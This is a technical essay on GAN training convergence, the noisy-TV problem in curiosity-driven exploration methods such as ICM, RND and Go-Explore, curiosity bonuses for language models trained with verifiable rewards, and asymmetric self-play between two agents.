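*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes a GAN, the Dirac-GAN, that reduces to almost the same thing as the $xy$ game. Every real example is the number 0. The generator always outputs one number, $\theta$, and the discriminator gives an input $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a high score means "fake". Each network has a single parameter, and the equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$.

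If $\theta$ is positive, the discriminator raises its slope $\psi$ so that the generator's output scores higher than the real data point at 0. The generator follows the slope down towards 0. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so it overshoots, and the same thing happens in reverse on the other side. With the 2014 loss, updating both networks simultaneously moves their parameters away from the equilibrium at every learning rate. When Mescheder and colleagues alternated the updates, the parameters moved in stable cycles.

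Nothing in this game flattens the discriminator once the generator is right, because the only real example sits at 0 and scores 0 at any slope. The same can happen with pictures. The arrangements of pixels that look like photographs probably form a very thin sheet among all possible arrangements, and nothing in the real data makes the discriminator flat in directions that lead off the sheet. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter had earlier proved that gradient training converges near the equilibrium if the data are spread out smoothly and don't lie on such a sheet. Mescheder and colleagues showed that the proof needs this condition.

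### Two learning rates

One remedy is to let the discriminator learn faster than the generator. If the generator moves slowly enough, the discriminator always stays near its best reply, which is roughly what the 2014 proof assumed. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, made this precise with a 1997 theorem by Vivek Borkar. Let $a(n)$ be the generator's learning rate at step $n$ and $b(n)$ the discriminator's. Both must shrink, but not too fast:

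$$\sum_n a(n) = \sum_n b(n) = \infty, \qquad \sum_n a(n)^2 < \infty,\quad \sum_n b(n)^2 < \infty, \qquad \frac{a(n)}{b(n)} \to 0.$$

For instance, $a(n)=1/n$ and $b(n)=1/n^{0.6}$ satisfy all of these conditions. Each rate has an infinite sum, so the networks' parameters can move as far as necessary, and the squares of each rate have a finite sum, so the noise from random batches dies out. Under further assumptions, training then converges to a local equilibrium.

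The further assumptions are demanding. The gradients must vary smoothly, which rules out networks built from the common ReLU unit, whose slope jumps at zero. For every fixed generator, the discriminator must also have a stable point to converge to, and that point must move smoothly as the generator changes. The $xy$ game fails this condition because, if $x$ stays fixed at 1, the gradient pushes $y$ upwards forever. Mescheder and colleagues tried separate learning rates on the Dirac-GAN and found that this did not help.

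Heusel and colleagues suggest meeting the condition with weight decay, a term in the loss that pulls parameters towards zero. In the $xy$ game this could mean subtracting $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2$ from the second player's payoff, which makes $y=x/\gamma$ the best reply to $x$. If the first player learns slowly enough that it always faces this reply, its gradient pushes $x$ towards zero with force $x/\gamma$, as in ordinary gradient descent on $x^2/(2\gamma)$.

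In experiments by Heusel and colleagues, separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator gave better results than conventional training on four image datasets and one text dataset. To measure image quality, they introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is now a standard score. These results support the use of separate rates more than they support the convergence theorem. Heusel and colleagues searched for rates that disturbed the discriminator little enough, and they note that this can mean a higher rate for the generator than for the discriminator.

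### Gradient penalties

A more direct remedy is to charge the discriminator for having a slope. Mescheder and colleagues add the following penalty to its loss, which they call $R_1$:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big].$$

Here $D$ is the discriminator's raw score, before any conversion to a probability. The penalty measures how sharply that score changes when a real picture changes slightly. A second version, $R_2$, measures the same sensitivity for generated pictures.

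In the Dirac-GAN both reduce to $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, and their effect shows up in the eigenvalues of the game near equilibrium. These are the numbers that describe how a small displacement develops over time:

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}.$$

The constant $f'(0)$ is the slope of the loss at zero. Displacements from the equilibrium shrink when the eigenvalues have a negative real part and rotate when they have an imaginary part. Without a penalty ($\gamma=0$), the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, so displacements only rotate. Any positive $\gamma$ adds a pull towards the equilibrium, and at $\gamma=2|f'(0)|$ the rotation disappears. In the $xy$ game, the same penalty with $\gamma=1$ brings the players from a distance of 1 to below 0.01 in 100 simultaneous steps of 0.1. Without it, they end at a distance of 1.64.

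Mescheder and colleagues prove the same kind of convergence for general GANs with either penalty, if the learning rates are small enough and training starts close enough to an equilibrium. They also assume that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation from it. The proof doesn't cover how the networks get that close from random initial parameters, which takes up most of training.

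On four simple two-dimensional datasets, the $R_1$ penalty gave slightly better results than unpenalized training. On all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, and on portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, unpenalized training quickly collapsed to a narrow range of images, while the penalty kept training stable. The image experiments had no reliable way to detect a failure to converge, so their stable samples are only indirect evidence that the theory explains the improvement.

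The theory also makes at least one popular method look worse than it is in practice. The Wasserstein GAN limits the discriminator's slope and replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance. Neither it nor its common variant WGAN-GP converges for the Dirac-GAN when the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step. Yet Mescheder and colleagues point out that other researchers have used WGAN-GP successfully on real images. A GAN can evidently produce good images while its parameters keep moving, so convergence makes training easier but may not be necessary.

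### What the zero-sum form contributes

Since the simplest zero-sum game already fails, it would be natural to blame the opposition between the players. Balduzzi and colleagues show that games without it can do much worse. They study what they call smooth markets, in which each player $i$ has a payoff

$$\pi_i = f_i(w_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} g_{ij}(w_i,w_j), \qquad g_{ij}+g_{ji}=0.$$

The term $f_i$ depends only on the player's own parameters $w_i$. Every interaction is between two players, and one gains what the other loses. The 2014 game has this form with a single pair of players, and training a network against altered examples has it with one adversary per example.

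Their smallest case is the $xy$ game with some damping. The payoffs are $w_1w_2-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}w_1^2$ and $-w_1w_2-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}w_2^2$. With infinitely small gradient steps, half the squared distance from equilibrium changes at the rate

$$w_1(w_2-\epsilon w_1)+w_2(-w_1-\epsilon w_2) = -\epsilon\,(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

The interaction terms cancel, leaving only the damping, so the players spiral inward. If both players gained from $w_1w_2$, these terms would add up instead of cancelling. For small $\epsilon$, the players would then drive each other's values to infinity, even though each payoff has a single maximum when the other player's value is fixed.

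Balduzzi and colleagues prove that in any smooth market, players that start near enough to a strict local equilibrium converge to it, whatever their learning rates. An equilibrium is strict if every small change a player makes leaves that player worse off. In a small simulation, the researchers cut one player's learning rate to an eighth. The damped $xy$ game hardly changed, but a game in which only one player responded to the other became unstable.

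The theorems apply to continuous time, and the authors warn that real, finite steps need a more delicate analysis. In the damped $xy$ game, for example, simultaneous steps of 0.1 converge only if $\epsilon$ is greater than about 0.05. Below that, the outward drift from the finite steps outweighs the damping. The theorem on attraction also requires damping on both players, which is stricter than necessary for GANs, since the gradient penalty damps only the discriminator and still works in the Dirac-GAN.

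### When the discriminator wins too easily

Few GANs use the 2014 game exactly as written. Early in training the generator's pictures are poor, and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The generator then gets almost no gradient, just when it has the most to learn. Write $s$ for the discriminator's raw score of a generated picture, which it converts to the probability $D = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The generator is trying to lower $\log(1-D)$, whose derivative is

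$$\frac{\partial \log(1-D)}{\partial s} = -D.$$

If the discriminator gives the picture a 0.001 probability of being real, the size of the gradient is only 0.001. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended in the 2014 paper that the generator be trained to lower $-\log D$ instead. The derivative of this loss is $-(1-D)$, which at the same point has a size of 0.999, about a thousand times larger. Researchers call this the non-saturating loss.

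The new loss still rewards the generator for raising $D$, but the game is no longer zero-sum. Suppose the discriminator lowers its rating of a generated picture from 0.5 to 0.01. Its own loss on that picture falls by about 0.68, from $-\log 0.5$ to $-\log 0.99$, while the generator's loss rises by about 3.9, from $-\log 0.5$ to $-\log 0.01$. Goodfellow notes that no single value function describes this version of the game, and that the only motivation for it is to give each player a strong gradient when that player is losing.

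The standard argument about Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't describe the non-saturating loss that practitioners mostly use, and the theorems about smooth markets don't strictly cover it either. Departing from the exact form these results assume doesn't necessarily hurt convergence. In the Dirac-GAN, Mescheder and colleagues found that training with this loss does converge in continuous time, although extremely slowly.

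Another response to an overly strong discriminator is to weaken it, and many practitioners try to keep the two networks in balance. Goodfellow was sceptical of this because the generator needs a good estimate of $p/(p+q)$, which only a discriminator close to its optimum provides. He preferred to change the loss and leave the discriminator strong, though he did recommend training it towards 0.9 instead of 1 on real pictures so that it doesn't become overconfident. His view implies that the discriminator should take several steps for each generator step, but he admitted that this usually brought no clear improvement.

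### Mode collapse

In mode collapse, the GAN version of generator collapse, the generator turns many different random inputs $z$ into the same or nearly the same picture. According to Goodfellow, complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common. A generator may, for example, produce many pictures of the same dog from different angles.

His explanation is that the order of the two optimizations matters. In $\min_G\max_D V$, the generator has to do well against a discriminator that will respond to it, so its best choice is to reproduce the full data distribution. In $\max_D\min_G V$, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator, and its best choice is to produce only the picture that this discriminator rates most likely to be real. Gradient steps on both networks don't clearly favour either order, and training often results in something like the second even though researchers want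 the first.

In the cats and dogs example, if the discriminator gives cats 0.36 and dogs 0.83, the generator does best by drawing only dogs. The best discriminator for that generator gives dogs 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, and cats 1. The generator then does best by drawing only cats, and so on. Goodfellow's tutorial reproduces an experiment by Luke Metz and colleagues in which a generator did this on a ring of separate clusters of points. Mode collapse can be seen as a form of cycling here, because the generator covered one cluster at a time and moved on whenever the discriminator learned to reject that cluster.

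Some researchers had blamed mode collapse on the Jensen–Shannon divergence because they thought it might favour a few good pictures over complete coverage. Goodfellow gives two reasons to doubt this. GANs also collapse when they minimize other divergences, including one that strongly penalizes missing any kind of real picture. And generators often produce fewer kinds of picture than their capacity allows, which none of these divergences rewards. He concludes that the training procedure causes the collapse.

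The remedies he describes change that procedure. With minibatch features, the discriminator compares each picture with others in the same batch, so it can detect that the generator's pictures are too similar. In an unrolled GAN, the program calculates how the discriminator would change over the next few training steps and takes the generator's gradient through those changes. A generator that switched entirely to dogs would then be penalized for how the discriminator would adjust. Looking ahead ten or fewer steps noticeably reduced the problem, although fully optimizing the discriminator takes tens of thousands of steps. At the time of the tutorial, nobody had made unrolling work on a dataset as large as ImageNet. Language models that write their own training problems lose variety in a similar way, but they have no collection of real examples to counteract this.

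### Who had the idea first

Schmidhuber (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity*, argues that a GAN is his 1990 system of a controller and a world model in a very simple environment. In each trial, the controller receives only random numbers as input and takes a single action, which is to output a picture. In a fixed share of trials, the program replaces this picture with a real one from a given set. The environment returns 1 if the picture is in the set and 0 if it isn't. The world model predicts the environment's response, so it acts as the discriminator. Schmidhuber also credits Olli Niemitalo with describing, on a 2010 web page, a conditional GAN, whose generator receives an input such as part of a picture.

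Schmidhuber's setup matches the 2014 game in overall structure, including the gradient that runs through one network into the other, but the two label pictures differently. Schmidhuber's environment counts a picture as real if it is in the set, even if it is a generated copy, whereas the 2014 game labels pictures by where they came from, so the same copy counts as fake. Because of the 2014 rule, even a perfect discriminator ends up at one half when the generator matches the data. Under Schmidhuber's rule, a perfect world model would make no errors, and the controller would have nothing to gain from realism. In practice, a generator almost never reproduces a training picture pixel for pixel, so the two rules nearly always give the same labels.

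How much credit the 1990 work deserves depends on what counts as the invention. It describes the general scheme, and Schmidhuber is right that this scheme is broader than a GAN, since its controller can act over many steps and its world model can predict much more than one bit. But the tests reported in 1990 used external goals and generated no images. The analysis of the optimal discriminator and the demonstration on images came in 2014.

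The dispute over predictability minimization, Schmidhuber's 1991 method for finding independent codes, is narrower. Goodfellow and colleagues didn't mention the method in the June 2014 version of the GAN paper, but they discussed it in the version published at the NIPS conference that December, in a passage Schmidhuber quotes and disputes. They wrote that competition between the networks was the only training criterion in a GAN, whereas predictability minimization was "only a regularizer" that kept a network's hidden units independent while the network learned some other task. They also denied that predictability minimization was a minimax game with a value function that one side maximizes and the other minimizes.

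Schmidhuber replies that there was no other task, and that his 1996 and 1999 papers state explicitly that the encoder maximizes essentially the same function the predictor minimizes. The published objective supports him on this point. But the earlier description fits some of the first versions. By his own account, one variant also trained a decoder to reconstruct the data from the code, and some had an extra term that increased the variance of the code units. He and his co-authors dropped both in several papers after 1993.

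Predictability minimization still differs from a GAN in that it turns data into codes that look random, whereas a GAN turns random codes into data. Schmidhuber points out that the earlier method could also have generated data, by feeding random codes to the decoder, but concedes that, to his knowledge, none of the papers on it mentioned this use. He adds that the convergence proof of Heusel and colleagues also applies to predictability minimization, with the same restriction to local equilibria. He leaves open, as a question for experiment, whether a GAN with an added encoder would learn independent codes more easily than the 1991 method.

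## Curiosity rewards in video games and the problem of noise

Unlike a GAN's generator, a curious agent has no real examples to steer it away from noise. Schmidhuber's early tests of curiosity used very small worlds. Starting in 2017, researchers tried it at scale in video games, where the agent sees only the pixels on the screen. The generator in these systems is the agent's policy, the network that chooses actions. The predictor is usually a network that forecasts what the agent will see next.

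### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pixels are a poor thing to predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. It is very hard to forecast where each leaf will be, so an agent with a reward for pixel errors would keep watching the tree, although the leaves don't affect it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) is meant to leave such things out of the prediction. It has three parts:

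1. An encoder turns each screen $s_t$ into a list of 288 numbers, the features $\phi(s_t)$.
2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive screens and guesses which action $a_t$ the agent took between them.
3. A forward model takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.

The policy's reward is the forward model's error, multiplied by a constant $\eta$:

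$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2.$$

The encoder trains together with the inverse model, so it keeps whatever helps tell the agent's actions apart. When the agent turns left, the walls slide across the screen, and the features have to reflect that movement. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so nothing in the training makes the encoder represent them.

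Only part of this system is a zero-sum game. The forward model trains to reduce its loss $L_F$, which is half the squared error, and the policy's reward is exactly $\eta L_F$. If the game itself gives no reward, these two are opponents, apart from the scaling. The inverse model is outside the contest. It reduces its own loss $L_I$ by guessing actions correctly, and the policy earns nothing by making it guess wrong. Pathak and colleagues write the whole system as

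$$\min_{\theta_P,\theta_I,\theta_F}\Big[-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] + (1-\beta)L_I + \beta L_F\Big],$$

where $\theta_P$, $\theta_I$ and $\theta_F$ are the parameters of the policy, the inverse model (with the encoder) and the forward model. With $\beta=0.2$, the inverse loss counts four times as much as the forward loss. It also prevents a cheap solution. An encoder that gave every screen the same features would bring the forward error to zero, but the inverse model could then no longer guess the action.

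The policy receives only the size of the forward model's error and trains by ordinary reinforcement learning. It gets no gradient from the model, unlike the 1990 controller.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*, with a reward of 1 for finding a vest. When the agents started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, the agent with the module reached it every time, while a standard agent without curiosity never learned to reach it. From 350 steps away, the agent with the module succeeded in 66 percent of runs, presumably two out of three, since the researchers ran each method three times. An agent that predicted pixels never succeeded from that distance.

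The researchers then replaced 40 percent of the agent's view with white noise. From the nearer start, the agent with the module still got a perfect score, while the pixel-predicting agent, which had solved that task without noise, struggled. But this kind of noise was easy to handle because the agent's actions didn't affect it.

### Playing 54 environments without a score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested how far agents get on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, Pong with curious players on both sides, and two versions of a 3D maze. In the main experiments, the agents never received the score, which was used only to evaluate them.

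The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, because an agent that knows when it has died can do well without being curious. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, death was just another change of screen, and the agent could keep earning rewards after it. Agents still learned to avoid dying because it took them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

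This explains many of the high scores. In *Breakout*, each hit removes a brick and leaves a more complicated pattern, so the agent keeps seeing something new and scoring points as long as it keeps the ball in play. In *Pong*, however, the agent's rallies got longer while its score levelled off, which suggests it was maximizing bounces and not points. When curious agents controlled both sides, the rallies eventually grew so long that the emulator broke down and began cycling through random background colours.

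The curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75 percent of the Atari games with inverse-model features, and in 70 percent with features from a fixed random network. (A caption in the same paper gives 71 and 67 percent for most of the training period.) Random play is a weak baseline, and the curious agent did worse than it in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works as often as it does because game designers place new sights along the path to success. If so, the result is weaker evidence about environments that nobody designed to be interesting.

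Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Random features did surprisingly well for the output of an untrained network. Inverse-model features beat random features in only 55 percent of the Atari games, but transferred better to new *Mario* levels.

### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues did not see the noisy-TV problem in these games, so they built a test for it. In their nine-room maze, the agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. An agent trained on that reward alone never found the room, while a curious agent usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both random features and inverse-model features. Some agents eventually reached the goal consistently, but only after much longer training.

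The inverse model doesn't help because the agent itself causes the noise. To distinguish "change the channel" from "turn left", the encoder has to represent what is on the television, and the forward model then has to predict a random picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) identifies this as the weak point of inverse-model features. Counting how often the agent has visited each state and rewarding rare states is not a feasible alternative when almost every screen is unique.

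### Random Network Distillation

Several of the same researchers soon proposed giving the predictor a different question. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two networks besides the policy. The target network $f$ starts with random parameters and never changes. The predictor $\hat f$ trains to copy the target's output on the screens the agent sees, and the agent's reward is the remaining difference:

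$$r_t = \big\|\hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1})\big\|^2.$$

The target assigns a fixed, arbitrary output to every screen. The predictor learns the outputs for screens similar to those it has trained on and gets the others wrong, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a screen is. The policy and the predictor are still adversaries, but the target is not trained against either.

According to Burda and colleagues, a prediction can be wrong for four reasons:

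- The predictor has seen too few similar examples. This is the only error that should earn an exploration reward.
- The outcome is random.
- The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too simple for the task.
- Training has failed to find the best parameters.

Random Network Distillation (RND) removes the error due to randomness, because the target always gives the same output for the same screen. It also removes the error due to an unsuitable predictor, because the designer can choose a target that the predictor can copy. It doesn't remove the error due to failures of training. The method would stop working if training were too good, since a predictor that copied the target perfectly would make no errors on new screens either. This didn't happen in a test with handwritten digits, where the error on a digit fell only as the predictor saw more examples of it.

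A forward model must predict which side of a tossed coin will land up, and it never learns to. RND receives the coin as input only after it has landed, and both sides soon become familiar. The same is true of a television with a limited number of channels. But static never repeats, so every screen of it is new. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) reports a maze experiment in which a noisy television kept distracting an RND agent, which scored no higher than the 0.85 of an agent without curiosity. Adding a memory module that learned to reconstruct the surprises themselves, and so discounted familiar kinds, raised the score to 0.9. Since the task was largely solvable without curiosity, this is mainly evidence about how much harm the noise does.

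On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND reached a mean score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. The average human score is 4,753, and the best earlier result without demonstrations or access to the game's memory was 3,700. Most of these experiments used nearly 2 billion frames of play. The best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms.

For comparison, Burda and colleagues kept the rest of the system and used a forward model's error as the agent's reward. The agent scored 400 and settled into moving back and forth between two rooms. The test version of the game uses sticky actions, so it sometimes repeats the previous action and ignores the new one. At the edge of a room, the forward model therefore couldn't predict whether the next step would take the agent across. Sticky actions had unintentionally created a noisy television, and similar behaviour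 appeared in two other games.

RND's gains were less consistent on other games. It scored 1,859 on *Venture*, compared with 0 without the bonus, but it made little difference on *Solaris*, and agents with and without the bonus found no positive reward on *Pitfall!* The researchers conclude that RND can handle local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not planning over long periods. For example, to finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors and pass up the immediate rewards for opening nearer ones. The RND agent rarely found this strategy.

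### Rewarding disagreement

Another answer to noise is to train several predictors and reward the agent for going where they disagree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use $k=5$ forward models, which start with different parameters and train on different samples of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|f_i(s_t,a_t)-\bar f(s_t,a_t)\big\|^2,$$

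where $\bar f$ is the average prediction. Suppose a coin gives 0 or 1, and five new models predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The reward is 0.04. After many tosses all five predict about 0.5 and the reward is close to zero, although each model's squared error is still 0.25.

This game is no longer zero-sum, because the models minimize their prediction error while the policy maximizes the variance among their predictions. If all five models make the same mistake, their predictions don't vary, so the agent gets no reward for investigating it. Schmidhuber's 1997 system, in which two "brains" bet on outcomes, had the same weakness.

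Disagreement worked better than prediction error in the maze with the television, and the two were about equal without the television. The variance also doesn't depend on what happens next, so the gradient can pass directly from the models into the policy, much as in the 1990 system. The researchers used this to train a real robot arm. After 700 interactions, the arm made contact with unfamiliar objects in about 67 percent of its attempts, compared with 17 percent for random actions and 1 percent for an agent trained on prediction error. The prediction-error agent differed in both reward and training method, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) later used a disagreement reward to train an exploration policy in a learned world model.

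Even without noise, a complex environment may contain more facts than any agent could ever learn, and a curiosity reward doesn't separate the few that matter for a task from the rest. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this problem the curse of curiosity.

### When the reward runs out

In the schemes above, the reward for a place fades as the predictors learn it. Designers want this, but it can leave the agent without a reward to guide it. Pathak and colleagues saw this happen with ICM in *Super Mario Bros.* An agent trained on the first level covered a mean distance of 319 on the third level without further training. After they trained it further on the third level with curiosity as its only reward, the mean fell to 98. The agent couldn't get past a difficult point and had already learned everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated.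 It had exhausted the part of the level it could reach, although the rest was new and quite possibly learnable.

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a related failure called detachment. Suppose an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, then by chance wanders into the eastern one, finds plenty of reward there and explores the whole maze. The unexplored half of the western maze would still give a reward, but the path to it no longer does, because the agent used up that reward on its first visit. Meanwhile, the network has probably forgotten the route. Aubret and colleagues attribute detachment to both the distance of the remaining intrinsic reward and the forgetting.

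Even an agent that remembers the route may fail to follow it, because most learning algorithms add random actions to try new behaviour. If each action had a 5 percent chance of being random and ruining the attempt, an agent would complete a 100-step route about 0.6 percent of the time. Ecoffet and colleagues call this derailment.

### Resetting novelty every episode

One way to keep the reward from running out is to restore it. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, give the agent a memory that starts empty in every episode. The reward is roughly

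$$r_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_t}}\cdot\min\{\max\{\alpha_t,1\},\,5\},$$

where $n_t$ estimates how often the agent has been in a similar state during the current episode, and $\alpha_t$ comes from an RND error that compares the state with everything the agent has ever seen. A state earns half as much on its fourth visit in an episode as on its first, but in the next episode it earns the full amount again. The RND factor can multiply the reward by up to 5 for unfamiliar states and never reduces it below the episodic part. To ignore irrelevant changes on the screen, the memory stores features from an inverse model, as in ICM.

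The main term of the reward comes from a memory lookup, so much of the original contest between two learners is gone. Because this reward never disappears, an agent that followed it would never switch to playing for points. The researchers therefore trained one network to follow a range of policies, from one that gives curiosity a large weight to one that gives it none.

The agent reached a mean score of 8,400 on *Pitfall!*, where earlier agents without demonstrations or hand-made features had scored nothing. However, it was tested without sticky actions, which make the game harder. *Agent57* (2020) presents a successor that exceeded average human scores on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, again under mostly deterministic conditions. Agent57 also needed a lot of play. A table in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its score on *Alien* as about 253,000 after 90 billion frames,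 but about 3,100 after 1 billion. A newer agent, MEME, reached about 84,000 after 1 billion frames.

### Returning to stored states

Go-Explore deals with detachment and derailment directly, and has no predictor at all during exploration. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and repeats a simple loop:

1. It picks a situation from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
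2. It returns there without exploring on the way, usually by reloading a saved state of the game.
3. It explores from there, in the Atari experiments with 100 random actions.
4. It adds any new situations to the archive, along with the actions that led to them.

The first version detects new situations by shrinking each screen to a grid of 11 by 8 grey blocks and treating screens that look the same at this resolution as one situation. The loop produces recordings of good play but no policy that can handle unexpected events, so a second phase trains a network on the recordings with sticky actions switched on.

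In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) report a mean score of 43,791 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, nearly four times the previous best of 11,618 under the same test conditions. They also tried a version that groups situations by hand-coded information, such as the room and the player's position, and another that returns to a situation by following a learned policy instead of reloading a saved state.

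| Method | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration bonus | 2,497 | 0 |
| Forward-model error | 400 | 0 |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 |
| Average human | 4,753 | about 6,460 |
| Go-Explore, saved states | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, learned return, hand-coded information | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Go-Explore, saved states, hand-coded information | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

The version of Go-Explore that learns to return shows that reloading isn't essential to the result. But every Go-Explore score in the table depends on either reloading or hand-coded information, and RND used neither.

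A simulated robot task allows a fairer comparison. The robot had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only if it succeeded. Ecoffet and colleagues rewarded a rival agent for visiting rare situations, using the same hand-coded grouping as Go-Explore. The rival had found no successful placement after a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used in its exploration phase. Go-Explore could still reload states and the rival could not, so the advantage doesn't come from memory alone. In *First Go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of exploring after the agent reaches a chosen state by switching this step on and off within the same algorithm. In a range of small mazes and simulated robot tasks, agents reached more varied states and performed better with it on.

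There is also some doubt about how much exploration bonuses help in general. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested several recent bonuses with one fixed learning algorithm, Rainbow. The bonuses brought no significant improvement on *Montezuma's Revenge* or on the hard-exploration games as a group, and on easier games they sometimes made the agent worse than plain random exploration. RND's improvement from 2,497 to 8,152 was also measured with one fixed algorithm, so a better learner can't explain it. A bonus probably has to suit the algorithm and the amount of training, and a gain in one setup may not carry over to another.

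### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same ideas to language models that train on problems with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a fixed rule compares the answer with a reference. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) credits large-scale RLVR with longer reasoning and much better performance on complex problems. Exploration is a problem because the model tends to settle early on a few ways of answering. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) tracks this through entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Once entropy is close to zero, the model keeps producing the same attempts and has nothing new to learn from.

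Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, add two curiosity bonuses to the reward for a correct answer. One is the perplexity of the model's own response, which for a response $o$ of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) to a question $q$ is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t\mid q, o_{<t})\Big).$$

The perplexity is 2 if the model gave each token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gave each a probability of one tenth. The bonus therefore favours responses that were unlikely under the model. Dai and colleagues show mathematically that it penalizes confident errors and encourages variety among correct answers. On its own, the bonus would also favour gibberish, the equivalent of static here, but gibberish rarely ends in the right answer, so it rarely earns the main reward.

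Their other bonus works like the disagreement reward. Several output heads of a critic network each estimate how much reward to expect, and the bonus is the variance of these estimates. Dai and colleagues connect it to the older practice of rewarding rarely visited states.

Go-Explore also has a counterpart for language models. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds the points in a chain of reasoning where the model was most uncertain and has it continue from each of them several times. Derailment is hardly an issue for a language model, because the text so far is a saved state that the program can reload exactly. On AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, the paper reports more stable training and a larger share of fully correct solutions. The set has only 30 problems, so small differences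 are weak evidence.

Both methods use the model's own uncertainty to decide which attempts earn a bonus or where to make more attempts, instead of having the model play against a separate predictor whose errors are its reward. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) moves further from the original scheme and uses uncertainty only to trigger a search. When an agent that operates phone apps is unsure about an unfamiliar app, it looks up information and stores it for later use. *Guided-RLVR* (October 2026) proposes another way to guide exploration in RLVR.

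## One agent sets tasks for another: asymmetric self-play

In asymmetric self-play, the generator earns its reward by setting tasks that a second agent is slow to complete, whereas a curious agent earns it by reaching situations that its predictor can't forecast. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the scheme with two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same simulated body. Alice sets the tasks and Bob attempts them.

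Alice acts first, until she chooses a special stop action that hands control to Bob. If the environment is reversible, Bob must return it to its starting state. If the program can reset the environment, it does so after Alice's turn, and Bob must reach the state in which she stopped. For instance, in a maze with a light switch and a door, Alice might turn off the light and open the door. Bob would then have to undo both changes in the first case, or repeat them from the original maze in the second.

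Neither game needs an outside reward. Bob is supposed to learn his way around the environment, so that he later needs fewer attempts to learn the target task, a real task in the same environment. Alice plays no part in the target task.

### What Alice and Bob earn

Let $t_A$ be the number of steps Alice takes before she stops, $t_B$ the number Bob takes, and $g$ a factor that keeps these rewards on the same scale as those of the target task. The rewards are

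$$R_B = -g\,t_B, \qquad R_A = g\,\max(0,\; t_B - t_A).$$

Take $g=0.01$, and suppose Alice stops after 10 steps and Bob needs 30. Bob's reward is −0.30 and Alice's is 0.20. The two add up to −0.10, which is $-g\,t_A$. This holds whenever Bob is slower, because

$$-g\,t_B + g\,(t_B - t_A) = -g\,t_A.$$

The game is therefore not zero-sum. If Alice had reached the same state in 5 steps, she would have earned 0.25, and Bob's reward would still have been −0.30.

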